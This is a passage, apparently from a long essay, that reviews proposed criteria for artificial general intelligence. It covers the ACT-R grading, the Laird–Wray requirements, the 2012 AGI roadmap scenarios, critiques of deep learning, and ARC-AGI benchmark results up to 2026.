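| Knowledge integration | Can it make everyday inferences, analogies and metaphors? | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Is it ready to take a language test? | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | Can it explain what phenomena such as subliminal perception are for? | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Can it produce every kind of human learning? | Better | Better |
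| Development | Can it account for how children's abilities develop? | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | Does it relate to human evolution and to other species? | Worst | Worst |
| Brain | Do its parts map fully onto the brain? | Best | Worse |

Anderson and Lebiere knew it was awkward to grade their own theory, ACT-R. They had planned to give letter grades to ACT-R alone, but reviewers persuaded them to add a second theory. They then decided it made no sense to mark their own theory in competition with a rival, so each grade shows how well a theory meets one criterion relative to the others. Every theory gets one "best", four "betters", two "mixeds", four "worses" and one "worst". ACT-R's "best" for timing means that timing is what ACT-R does best. Wayne Gray and two colleagues counted ACT-R's higher grades on six criteria as evidence for choosing it over connectionism, but this kind of ranking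 can't support a comparison between theories.

ACT-R earned its "best" rating because every step in it takes a stated amount of time. Anderson and Lebiere reported that their undergraduates could build models that predicted how long people would take, without adjusting any numbers to fit the data. Neural networks of the period produced an answer after some number of cycles, which researchers converted into seconds more or less arbitrarily. This criterion is much easier for an AGI to meet, because it only has to be fast enough for the job, whereas a theory of the human mind has to match how long people take.

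Connectionists had working models of several language abilities and a general account of how people learn them, while ACT-R researchers had modeled a few separate phenomena. Anderson and Lebiere still judged connectionist models "hardly ready to take the SAT", the American college entrance exam. Twenty years later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 on the exam's reading and writing section.

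The dispute about past tenses shows why networks had the advantage. In an ACT-R model by Niels Taatgen and Anderson, a child starts by recalling the past tense of a verb or copying the pattern of a similar one. The copying gradually turns into a general rule, "add *-ed*", and for a while the child says things like "gived". Frequent use then strengthens the memory of "gave" until the child uses it instead of the rule. This explains why common verbs are more often irregular, since people would forget a rare irregular form. But James McClelland and three colleagues pointed out that 59% of irregular English past tenses, such as "kept", are partly regular because they end in a "d" or "t" sound. The ACT-R model had to use either the general rule or the memory of a particular verb, so it gained nothing from this resemblance. What a network learns from "liked" also helps it produce "kept".

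McClelland and his colleagues argued that symbolic theories would keep improving by becoming more like networks. For language, this proved more correct than they could have foreseen. ACT-R's timing resembles human timing, which remains a separate achievement, and LLMs make no comparable predictions about how long a person would take.

The consciousness criterion had a different problem, because the grade depended almost entirely on how consciousness was defined. Both theories got "worse" in 2003. By 2007 Anderson had concluded that people are conscious of whatever is in the temporary stores that ACT-R's rules read from. In a passage collected in University at Buffalo's *Anderson & Lebiere (2003) quotes* (2009), he wrote, "I am willing to declare ACT-R conscious." His view had changed mainly because he interpreted the word differently, rather than because the system could do more.

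### Objections to the list

The test was still not neutral without a direct contest, because Anderson and Lebiere had chosen both the rival and the measures. Stephen Grossberg and Francisco Calvo Garzón both called classical connectionism a straw man, and each proposed a different kind of neural network as a stronger candidate. Sylvain Sirois thought the criterion of knowledge integration favoured symbolic theories. Newell had called it "symbols and abstractions", and Anderson and Lebiere renamed it because they thought he had confused a mechanism with its purpose.

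McClelland's group also questioned the value of breadth. They had once built a model of why people recognise a letter more easily inside a word than alone. It fitted the data fairly well but got the exact size of some effects wrong. Investigating the error showed them that they needed to add randomness throughout the process, not just at the moment of response. A researcher with 11 other criteria to meet might have accepted the approximate fit and moved on. That is a real drawback of Newell's approach, but Newell was worried that a precise theory of one ability might be impossible to combine with anything else. Steven Vere had suggested a compromise in 1992, a "cognitive decathlon" in which all-round systems compete with each other and don't have to beat the specialists in any one event.

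Other commentators thought the list left things out. Petros Gelepithis noticed that Anderson and Lebiere had dropped Newell's 1990 criterion that a mind must act on its own within a social community. David Spurrett wanted to add the requirement that a mind have a body. Skilled Tetris players often turn a falling piece on the screen to see whether it fits, because this is quicker and more reliable than imagining the turn. If people think partly by moving things, a theory that covers only what happens in the head is incomplete.

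Gelepithis also wanted to remove evolution from the list. He was clearly right for AGI, and the criteria for childhood development and the brain could go too, since an AGI doesn't have to copy people in these respects.

### From Newell's criteria to R0–R11

Laird, who had built Soar with Newell, later drew up a list of requirements for machines. *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI* (Laird and Wray, 2010) derives the 12 requirements, R0 to R11, from eight characteristics of the situations that a human-level intelligence has to deal with.

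According to the characteristics, the environment is complex and keeps changing, with regularities over different lengths of time. Other agents affect how well the agent performs, and its tasks can be complex, varied and new. The agent can perceive and do only so much at once, has limited computing power, and exists for a long time. Requirements follow from these characteristics. For instance, an agent with limited computing power in a changing world will sometimes have to act at once and sometimes have time to think, so it must be able to do both. An agent that exists for years will meet things that nobody prepared it for, so it has to keep learning.

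This list is more useful than Newell's because it gives reasons for its requirements. Someone who thinks a requirement is unnecessary can check which characteristic it came from and whether an AGI would have to face that characteristic. Laird and Wray thought the requirements were necessary but probably not sufficient. They also warned that if a system meets only some of them, it may be impossible to extend it to meet the rest without losing what it already has.

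### The roadmap

Wang recounts that mainstream AI researchers were not receptive to work on AGI, so those who wanted to pursue it started their own conferences in 2008 and a journal in 2009. In October 2009, part of this community met in Knoxville, Tennessee, to draw up a roadmap. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) came out of that meeting. Its 12 co-authors included Goertzel, Joscha Bach and Stuart Shapiro, who each had their own design for an AGI.

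They adopted Laird and Wray's requirements with one important change. R0 had called for a "fixed structure for all tasks", as in Soar. The new version required only that nobody had to reprogram the system for a new task, so a system could change its own structure as it developed. They were less confident about the list than Laird and Wray had been, and thought it was most likely neither necessary nor sufficient.

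Adams and colleagues added 14 areas of competence: perception, memory, attention, social interaction, planning, motivation, actuation (controlling a body), reasoning, communication, learning, emotion, modelling oneself and others, building and creation, and dealing with quantities. Each has several parts. Memory, for example, includes memory for events, for facts and for how to do things. They described the list as intuitive and meant it to stop researchers from testing only what their own system was good at.

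The roadmap's contributors considered putting the areas in order but decided against it, because different designs required opposite orders. Researchers in developmental robotics and deep learning usually wanted to work on perception and movement before language and inference, while those who used logic usually began with language and inference. An official order would have implied that some of them were working in the wrong sequence, which would have worked against the roadmap's aim of getting them to cooperate.

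This turned out to be good scientific judgment as well as good diplomacy. Deep networks became good at recognising images around 2012 and at using language around 2020, in the order the deep-learning researchers expected. But most of the progress on movement came after language, and controlling a body in an ordinary home is still difficult for these networks.

Adams and colleagues placed the roadmap's test scenarios on a map instead of in an order, with no routes between them. One side of the map shows Jean Piaget's four stages of childhood, from learning to move and perceive in infancy to reasoning about hypothetical cases in adolescence. The other side is based on Lev Vygotsky, who emphasised what children learn from other people and from tools such as books. Adams and colleagues refer to seven scenarios but describe only six. The map also shows a seventh, Nils Nilsson's employment test,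 as the destination.

### Games, stories and school

The video-game scenario requires a system to learn games that its developers have never seen, using only the picture, the sound, the controls and the score. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in a standard set, but it had to learn each game from scratch, with far more practice than a person would need. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is closer to meeting the scenario, because each environment was new to the model. However, those environments wait for the player to move, and the scenario also includes flight simulators and shooting games such as *Doom*. A model that thinks for several seconds before each move would be too slow to play *Doom* well. In November 2025 Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2, an agent that plays unfamiliar three-dimensional games with a virtual keyboard and mouse, but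 the company said the agent still had trouble with long tasks. AI systems have met the scenario for simple, slow games but not yet for the full range.

The preschool scenario comes in a virtual form and a robot form. One virtual task tests whether a system understands that people can have false beliefs. Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam watches. Sam leaves, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. The system must say where Sam thinks the ball is when he comes back. In 2024 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of tasks like this, about the same share as six-year-old children. Tomer Ullman had shown that small changes, such as making a container transparent, could make an earlier model give the wrong answer, so some of the success may have come from recognising a familiar type of story. Models have improved greatly since then, and the conversational parts of preschool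 are no longer a serious obstacle.

The robot version includes tasks that conversation can't cover. A teacher moves the robot's arms and legs into a position, and the robot has to stand normally and then return to that position. It should also remember events that brought it unusually large or small rewards better than other events. Robots can do some of these things, but nobody has shown one that can spend a morning at the blocks, the balls and the dressing-up corner and perform competently at all of them.

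The reading comprehension scenario requires a system to work through the primary-school reading curriculum and pass the usual assessments. The early books are harder for a machine than they seem because much of the story is in the pictures, and the system has to work out from a single drawing who the characters are and what they are doing. Later, it has to judge whether the author is being fair and the information is right. LLMs that can also process images do all of this well, and they have met this scenario more clearly than any other.

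In the story scenario, a system watches a cartoon or film and retells it in words, or reads a story and turns it into a film. Current models can describe short videos accurately, and since 2025 video generators such as Google's Veo 3 have produced clips with matching sound from written descriptions. Long films are harder to follow or produce because a character has to stay the same person for two hours. The scenario was partly meant for comparing machines with children, and machines now do very well on short stories.

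The school scenario puts a virtual student into a real secondary-school class. Hidden staff may see and hear for it if necessary, but it has to learn from the same textbook as its classmates, solve increasingly difficult problems and get on with them socially. Models that produce new mathematical proofs are far past secondary-school level academically. But if a model has already been trained on thousands of textbooks, its success in the class wouldn't show that it had learned anything from the assigned one.

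Adams and colleagues also wanted to measure how the virtual student affects the human students' learning. Some evidence comes from a study by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, who gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chat version did 48% better than a control group on the practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. A virtual student therefore needs more than knowledge of the material to be a good classmate, and the social half of this scenario remains mostly untested.

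### Coffee and other work for robots

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, once doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the scenario based on his remark, a robot knocks on the door, explains why it has come, finds the kitchen and the coffee things, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions but can't have physical help. If it has knocked on the wrong door, it should notice and behave politely. It should realise that a drip pot still works without its lid but a percolator doesn't. Most ten-year-olds could do this after a little practice.

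Robots can now do many of the separate parts. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Later that year one of its robots made espresso for most of a day, but on a machine it had practised with. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. A factory is much easier than a stranger's kitchen because the parts and their positions are largely known in advance.

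General-purpose language models can control robots too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, which is remarkable for a model that wasn't built to control robots. This is good evidence for R0, since a model that can write software could also do some physical tasks without anyone designing a new system. But the trial took place in a simulation, where mistakes do no physical damage.

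No robot has yet been shown to pass Wozniak's test, and a rough calculation suggests how much more reliable robots have to become. Suppose making coffee in an unfamiliar house takes ten steps, the steps are independent and a robot can't recover from a mistake. A robot that succeeds at 96% of steps would then finish the job 66% of the time (0.96<sup>10</sup>), and one that succeeds at 61% would finish less than 1% of the time. Real robots can often try again, which helps a lot, but some mistakes, such as spilling the coffee, can't be undone.

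Nilsson's employment test is further from being met. It requires general-purpose systems that can learn most paid human jobs, many of which involve manual work. Even in desk work, OpenAI's agents failed to complete most four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026.

Adams and colleagues also proposed a way to measure progress. If a system did well on tasks from 25% of the areas of competence, in several scenarios, its makers could claim interesting progress. At 50% the progress would be very substantial, and at 90% they would be almost there. An LLM can do at least some tasks from every area except perhaps actuation, which makes 13 of 14, or 93%. But if a system has to master every part of an area before the area counts, the same model fails perception because it can't smell or taste, and probably fails memory and learning as well. The measure is too vague to settle whether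 AGI is close, and Adams and colleagues admitted that they saw no obvious way to make it precise.

### Which requirements an LLM-based agent meets

An LLM-based agent repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a program or opening a file, and reads the result before choosing the next. It can usually save notes for later. The table compares such agents with the roadmap's version of the requirements.

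| Requirement | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| R0: New tasks need no reprogramming | Mostly | A user describes the task in words, but some tasks still need special software around the model |
| R1: Realise a symbol system | Yes | The agent can write and run programs |
| R2: Use knowledge specific to each sense | Partly | Good with images and sound, poor with touch and movement |
| R3: Use large bodies of diverse knowledge | Yes | Training covers more subjects than any person could study |
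| R4: Use knowledge at different levels of generality | Yes | It can apply a general principle or recall a particular case |
| R5: Use diverse levels of knowledge | Mostly | It can work with expert or scanty knowledge of a subject, but it may guess when it knows little |
| R6: Hold beliefs independent of current perception | Mostly | It keeps track of things it can't currently see, as long as they are in its working text or notes |
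| R7: Use rich, hierarchical control knowledge | Partly | It breaks tasks into steps well, but it fails more often on long tasks |
| R8: Use knowledge about its own thinking | Partly | Its confidence carries information, but its accounts of how it reached an answer can be false |
| R9: Deliberate briefly or at length | Yes | It can answer at once or reason for a long time |
| R10: Learn in diverse, comprehensive ways | Partly | It learns a great deal in training and can follow new examples, but it doesn't acquire every kind of skill by practice |
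| R11: Learn incrementally while working | Mostly not | Its connection strengths normally stay fixed after training, so it depends on notes |

R1 is the only requirement that is plainly closer to a method than to a capability, and whether an LLM meets it depends on what "symbol" means. Newell meant something that gives access to knowledge stored elsewhere, as a file name lets a program fetch a file. Only a limited amount of knowledge fits in any one place, so a mind has to fetch the rest when it needs it. An LLM does something similar through a mechanism called attention. For each word, the network calculates a list of numbers that represents what to look for, compares it with a list for each earlier word, and draws information mainly from the words that match best. Newell did not have matching by degree in mind, and someone could reasonably deny that it makes the network a symbol system.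 This hardly matters for the agent as a whole, because it can use actual file names and run programs.

Soar's strengths and weaknesses are almost the reverse of these. It learned new rules while it worked, so it met R11, which most current agents don't, and it had an explicit mechanism for setting its own subgoals. But people had to write most of its initial knowledge, so it fell far short of R3. Laird and Wray's warning about partial success applies to both kinds of system. Nobody found a practical way to give Soar as much knowledge as an LLM has, and engineers are still looking for a reliable way to make LLMs learn as continuously as Soar did.

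The results also cast doubt on how well the scenarios test the requirements. The workshop wanted tasks that would confront a system with all the requirements at once, yet LLMs met the reading scenario while mostly failing R11. Adams and colleagues had imagined a pupil that would improve as it moved from picture books to chapter books. An LLM has already been trained on more text than any school library holds, so it can pass every assessment without learning anything during them. To test R11, an examiner would have to teach the system something absent from its training data, continue for months, and check whether later lessons build on earlier ones.

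## What deep learning was said to lack, 2016 to 2021

The 2012 roadmap set out what a whole mind requires when no method came close to providing it. A few years later, deep networks were beating professional Go players and nearly matching people at recognising objects in photographs, so researchers began asking what deep learning still lacked. Their lists are easier to check than Newell's criteria because most name specific tasks that the networks of the time failed.

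### Five ingredients of human learning

Four cognitive scientists wrote the best known of these lists, *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016). They distinguished pattern recognition, which finds features that predict a label or a reward, from model building, which finds an account of how the world produces what the learner sees. Someone with such an account can explain events, imagine alternatives and plan. They thought people learn mainly by building models, and they named five ingredients that let people do it quickly:

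- Intuitive physics. By the age of two months, infants expect objects to move along smooth paths, to go on existing when hidden and not to pass through each other.
- Intuitive psychology. Someone who watches an expert steer away from the birds in a video game can infer that birds are dangerous without ever hitting one.
- Compositionality, which means making new ideas out of familiar parts. A person can understand an unfamiliar vehicle as two wheels, a platform, a post and handlebars.
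- Causality. The learner's model should resemble the process that really produced the data.
- Learning to learn. Earlier tasks should make later ones quicker.

Lake and colleagues were writing about machines modelled on human thought, and called it perfectly reasonable to build AI in other ways. They didn't say that every AGI must have these ingredients, and they took no position on whether engineers should build the ingredients in or have the machine learn them.

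### Handwritten characters and Frostbite

"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" (2016) took handwritten characters as its first test problem. The usual benchmark, MNIST, supplies about 6,000 images of each digit, and the best networks had reached an error rate of 0.2% on it, close to a person's. But people can recognise a new character after seeing it once. They can also copy it, divide it into strokes and invent others in the same style.

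Lake and colleagues had written a program, Bayesian Program Learning, that could do most of this. It represents a character as a small program for moving a pen, made up of strokes, their parts and the ways they join. Given one image, it searches for pen movements that could have produced that image, then calculates how likely the same movements are to have produced a second image. After training on five alphabets, it matched people at recognising new characters from one example. People were wrong 4% of the time, and the best networks trained on the same alphabets were wrong 23% of the time.

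The second problem was the 1983 Atari game *Frostbite*, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's DQN, a network that learned games from the screen and the score, had reached human level on 29 of 49 games but did badly on *Frostbite*. The table also includes Go, which Lake and colleagues discussed as well.

| Task | Human practice | Machine practice | Result |
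|---|---|---|---|
| *Frostbite* | A professional gamer, 2 hours | DQN, 924 hours | DQN reached less than 10% of the gamer's level |
| Go | Lee Sedol, perhaps 50,000 games | AlphaGo, 100 million games or more | AlphaGo won in 2016 |

Later versions of DQN reached 96% of the gamer's score, but still needed hundreds of hours of play. Two of the four researchers watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the gamer after 15 to 20 minutes of practice. People can also change goals immediately. A person who knows *Frostbite* can try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by only a little to spare the friend's feelings. DQN would have needed retraining to do either.

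Lake and colleagues accepted the objection that the human players had a lifetime of experience and DQN had none. They said this was their point, since a machine has to get that starting knowledge from somewhere. They doubted that ever more data could supply it. Adjusting the connection strengths of a fixed network might never produce the right structure "regardless of how much training data are available", and finding a better structure might take a slow search like evolution's.

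### DeepMind's reply

Nineteen DeepMind researchers accepted the list but disputed how to achieve what was on it. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), they argued that agents should build their own internal models with as little hand-engineering as possible. A scientist can write a model of physics or of pen strokes, but nobody could write one for human dialogue, Japanese cuisine or ice skating.

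They also questioned the comparison on characters. Lake and colleagues had complained that a rival network needed extensive training beforehand. But the pen-stroke program depended on its designer's own "pretraining", because the designer had to know a great deal about writing to give it its strokes. Unlike the pen-stroke program, the network could also be applied to faces without any change.

Botvinick and colleagues were happy to add general assumptions to networks, such as the one image networks already make that an object stays the same when it moves across a picture. They objected to building in facts about a particular subject.

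Large language models (LLMs) have mostly followed DeepMind's advice. They learned about dialogue and cuisine from text, without anyone writing a model of either. The doubt about data has held up less well than the list itself, but it was not completely wrong, because LLMs also depend on the transformer, a network design that people invented in 2017. The transformer relies on attention, which Lake and colleagues had named a year earlier as one of the most promising additions to deep learning.

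### Marcus, Russell and the US roadmap

*Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) lists ten limits. Deep learning needed too much data, transferred poorly to new situations, had no natural way to represent hierarchy, struggled with open-ended inference, and made little use of prior knowledge. It could not by itself tell causation from correlation, and it assumed a stable world. It was also opaque, easy to fool and hard to engineer with. Marcus didn't want to abandon deep learning, but thought AGI would also need other tools.

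Marcus traced many of these problems to one cause, which he had demonstrated in 1997 with a small network that learned to copy numbers. The network had one input unit and one output unit for each binary digit, and he trained it only on even numbers. It could then copy some even numbers that were not in its training data, but when given 15, it output 14.

The network was trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, which end in 0. The last output unit was therefore never on during training, and the network learned to keep it off. The last input unit was never on either, so the examples provided no signal for adjusting its connections. Given 1111, the network produced 1110. A person sees that the rule is "copy every digit", but the network had learned each digit separately. Marcus concluded that networks interpolate between their training examples and fail outside them.

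Stuart Russell's list is in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He thought AGI still needed several conceptual breakthroughs:

- Language and common sense, so that a machine could learn by reading.
- Cumulative learning of concepts and theories. The physicists who built detectors for gravitational waves relied on centuries of earlier theory, and no amount of raw data would have replaced it.
- The discovery of high-level actions. Someone travelling to a conference plans in steps such as "fly to Boston", and leaves the muscle movements until later.
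- Managing one's own thinking, which means deciding what is worth thinking about next.

Russell declined to predict when the breakthroughs would come. He pointed out that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

The last list comes from *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019), which came out of workshops held by two computing organisations and looked ahead to about 2040. It sought public funding, including a decade of support for national research centres, and named three priorities. "Integrated intelligence" meant combining separate skills and building shared stores of knowledge. "Meaningful interaction" meant working with people and letting users correct a system directly. "Self-aware learning" included learning from little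 data or from instruction, building causal models, and estimating how uncertain a conclusion is.

| Shared item | Lake and colleagues | Marcus | Russell | Gil and Selman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning quickly from earlier knowledge | Learning to learn | Data hunger, poor transfer, little prior knowledge | Cumulative learning | Learning from little data and from instruction |
| Building wholes out of parts | Compositionality | Hierarchy | High-level actions | Combining separate skills |
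| Understanding causes | Causality | Causation and correlation | Part of learning theories | Causal models |
| Everyday understanding | Intuitive physics and psychology | Open-ended inference | Common sense | Stores of world knowledge |

The four lists agree closely, but they weren't independent, since their writers read many of the same experiments and Marcus cites Lake and colleagues. The lists differ mainly on language. Russell put it first, while Lake and colleagues left it out because they expected it to build on the other ingredients. In machines, the other ingredients mostly built on language instead.

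### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet, then at Google, thought the field was measuring the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because engineers can buy skill with hand-written rules or unlimited practice. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out some details, the contribution of one task is

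skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over many tasks. Suppose two programs become equally good at the same new game, and one needs a quarter as much prior knowledge and experience as the other. By this formula it is four times as intelligent on that task. Chollet defined the quantities through the lengths of the shortest programs that would solve the task, so nobody can calculate them exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Solomonoff's weights.

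His puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, are a practical substitute. Each one shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair contains green outlines, and in the second grid the areas they enclose have turned yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with every square correct. The puzzles assume only "core knowledge" such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which overlaps heavily with what Lake and colleagues credited to infants. Because the puzzles require little knowledge and provide few examples, a high score should reflect efficient learning.

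ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but more puzzles in which several rules interact. ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games without instructions, followed in March 2026. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the benchmark's score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people take the first time they play. To get 100%, a system has to finish every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

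### The scores from 2020 to 2026

Zeng and colleagues report the ARC-AGI-3 scores from March and July 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September scores, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the December results, including those of the ARC-AGI-2 contest.

| Version | Date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | Contest winner | About 20% | – |
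| 1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, preview version | 88% | About $4,500 a task |
| 1 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 a task |
| 2 | Late 2025 | Contest winner | 24% | $0.20 a task |
| 2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54% | $15.72 a task |
| 2 | December 2026 | Contest winner | 91.25% | – |
| 3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| 3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
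| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% | $26,000 in total |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, with adapter | 99.9% | $19,000 in total |
| 3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard software | 81.2% | – |
| 3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, with adapter | 100% | – |

The contest figures and the commercial models' figures come from different hidden puzzles, so small differences between them mean little. The price of scoring about 90% on the first version fell by a factor of nearly 400 in a year, which is large enough to be clear despite the different puzzles. Contest entries run offline on limited hardware, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives their computing budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each.

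On ARC-AGI-3, much of the difference between scores comes from memory, because without the adapter a model keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored three times as high once it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. The standard software is fairer for comparing companies, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a human player doesn't forget every thought after each move.

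With the standard software, Astra also cost less to run at maximum effort than at medium effort, because it solved the games in fewer moves. It scored 38.6% for $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,000 at maximum effort. ARC Prize reports that with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

By Chollet's definition, this result is impressive but incomplete. Counting actions measures how much experience a system needs in the new game, but it leaves out what the system learned beforehand, which for an LLM is an enormous amount. Some systems start with very little. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small network that learned from scratch on roughly a thousand puzzles, though it scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network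 and scored 13% on public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 each. Faisal reports that by December 2026 a network with 76 million connection strengths, trained from scratch, had reached 36% on the contest's public leaderboard. Systems can therefore solve some of the puzzles without training on an internet's worth of text, but the highest scores so far have required it.

### Learning from few examples

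Marcus used an invented word to illustrate deep learning's need for large amounts of data. He defined a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears this definition can immediately say whether they have one, but Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning abstractions from a verbal definition. Two years later, GPT-3 could often do this, and language models now do it routinely. Gil and Selman had treated learning through instruction as part of a twenty-year programme.

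Video games took longer. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, which beat the human benchmark on the median Atari game after two hours of practice per game. *Frostbite* was still one of its worst games. The ARC-AGI-3 results are a better answer to the original challenge, because the games were new to Astra. An LLM-based player can also be given a new goal, such as losing on purpose, in a sentence.

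Deep learning still needs far more data than people do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than 100,000 times as many. Evolution may have done some of the child's learning in advance, as Botvinick and colleagues would reply, but the human genome is far too small to hold trillions of words, so people must be using what they hear more efficiently. LLMs learn quickly from examples only after this slow training, and what they learn in a conversation doesn't normally change their connection strengths, which is the problem of continual learning.

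### Compositionality

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested compositionality in 2017 with a small language of commands. They trained networks on "jump" by itself and on thousands of combinations of other words, such as "walk twice" and "run left", but never on "jump" combined with anything. The best network then carried out commands like "jump twice" correctly about 1% of the time. Marcus used their results as evidence for his point about hierarchy.

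In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google tested a model from the GPT-3 family on the same language. They showed it 14 examples and had it break each command into simpler ones before answering. It got at least 99% right on every version of the test, including one whose commands needed longer sequences of actions than any in the training set.

Lake and Baroni then compared a neural network directly with people, in a study published in 2023. They invented words for coloured dots and for operations on them. If "dax" means a red dot and "dax fep" means three red dots, then "zup fep" should mean three dots of whatever colour "zup" is. People gave the right answer about 81% of the time. A standard transformer did about as well, and made some of the same kinds of mistake, after it was trained on many small languages that gave the same words different meanings. It had no built-in rules for combining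 words, so it acquired compositionality through this training, a form of learning to learn. It still failed on sentences with a more complex structure than any in its training.

### Causality

Marcus warned that a network can easily learn that taller children tend to know more words without representing that growing up causes both. A language model can explain this example, but its training text includes many similar explanations.

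A 2025 experiment by Hanna Dettki, Lake and two colleagues is harder to dismiss. They described situations in which either of two causes could produce an effect, as in Pearl's alarm, and asked people and four language models how likely one of the causes was. GPT-4o and Claude correctly lowered their estimates when told that the other cause was present, and they came closer to the correct probabilities than people did. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro didn't. All the models, like people, sometimes treated unconnected causes as connected.

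The experimenters had told the models which things could cause which. Finding this out is harder because it usually requires acting and watching what changes. ARC-AGI-3 requires this on a small scale. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, this approach scored 99% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. In September, ARC Prize found that Astra did something similar, representing the games as logical rules in a shorthand it had made up.

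This is close to the pen-stroke program of 2015, which also explained its input by finding a program that could have produced it. A person chose the strokes for that program, whereas the models generate their own objects and rules, as Botvinick and colleagues had wanted. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product build symbolic models of its surroundings. He has a point about what the finished models look like, but he argued in 2018 that deep learning would need other tools to get there, and here a neural network produced the symbols.

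### Intuitive physics and psychology

In 2016 the best example of learned physics was a Facebook network that predicted whether towers of two to four blocks would fall. It needed more than 100,000 examples and could make only that prediction.

Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tried a more general approach in 2025. They trained their network, V-JEPA, on ordinary videos with parts hidden, to predict an abstract summary of the missing parts instead of every pixel. They then tested it with a method borrowed from research on infants, who look longer at impossible events. They showed the network pairs of clips, one possible and one in which, for example, an object vanished behind a screen, and checked which clip its predictions fitted worse. On one standard test, it picked out the impossible clip in 98% of pairs, though it had never been taught what an object was. Even a version trained on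 a single week of video did better than chance.

A few months later, researchers at the same company released IntPhys 2, a harder test with more complex scenes. Most of the models they tried did no better than guessing, while people were almost always right. Models have improved since, but the result shows how much a judgment about a model's grasp of intuitive physics can depend on the choice of test videos.

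AI has made more progress on intuitive psychology, at least in text, as GPT-4's results on false-belief stories showed. Researchers have done far less testing of whether AI can work out what a stranger wants by watching them in a real room.

### Shortcuts and overcome failures

Critics of deep learning usually respond to a high test score by saying that the system may have found a shortcut. Marcus cites an experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one irrelevant sentence to each passage in a reading test. The average score of 16 models fell from 75% to 36%. In 2024, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems, such as that some of the kiwis were small. One model's score fell by 65%, while that of OpenAI's o1-preview, the best at reasoning, fell by about 17%.

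Models can solve ARC-style puzzles with shortcuts too. In 2025 Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues asked models to give both the answer and the rule they had used. On text versions of the puzzles, the best models were as accurate as people, but they more often used a rule that happened to fit the examples and missed the intended idea.

If shortcuts explained most of the progress, scores should collapse on new tests of the same ability and then stay low. They have collapsed repeatedly, but they haven't stayed low. The o3 models that did well on ARC-AGI-1 scored only 3% or 4% on ARC-AGI-2, and leading models started below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. High scores took about five years on the first version, less than two on the second, and six months on the third if the adapter is allowed. Developers may have trained their models on similar games, which would make the later results less surprising,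 although that training wouldn't give a model the rules of a hidden game.

Low scores can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month that OpenAI tripled its own result by changing two settings, so part of what looked like an inability to learn came from settings that forced the model to forget. Anyone who discounts high scores because of shortcuts should also discount low scores because of problems like this.

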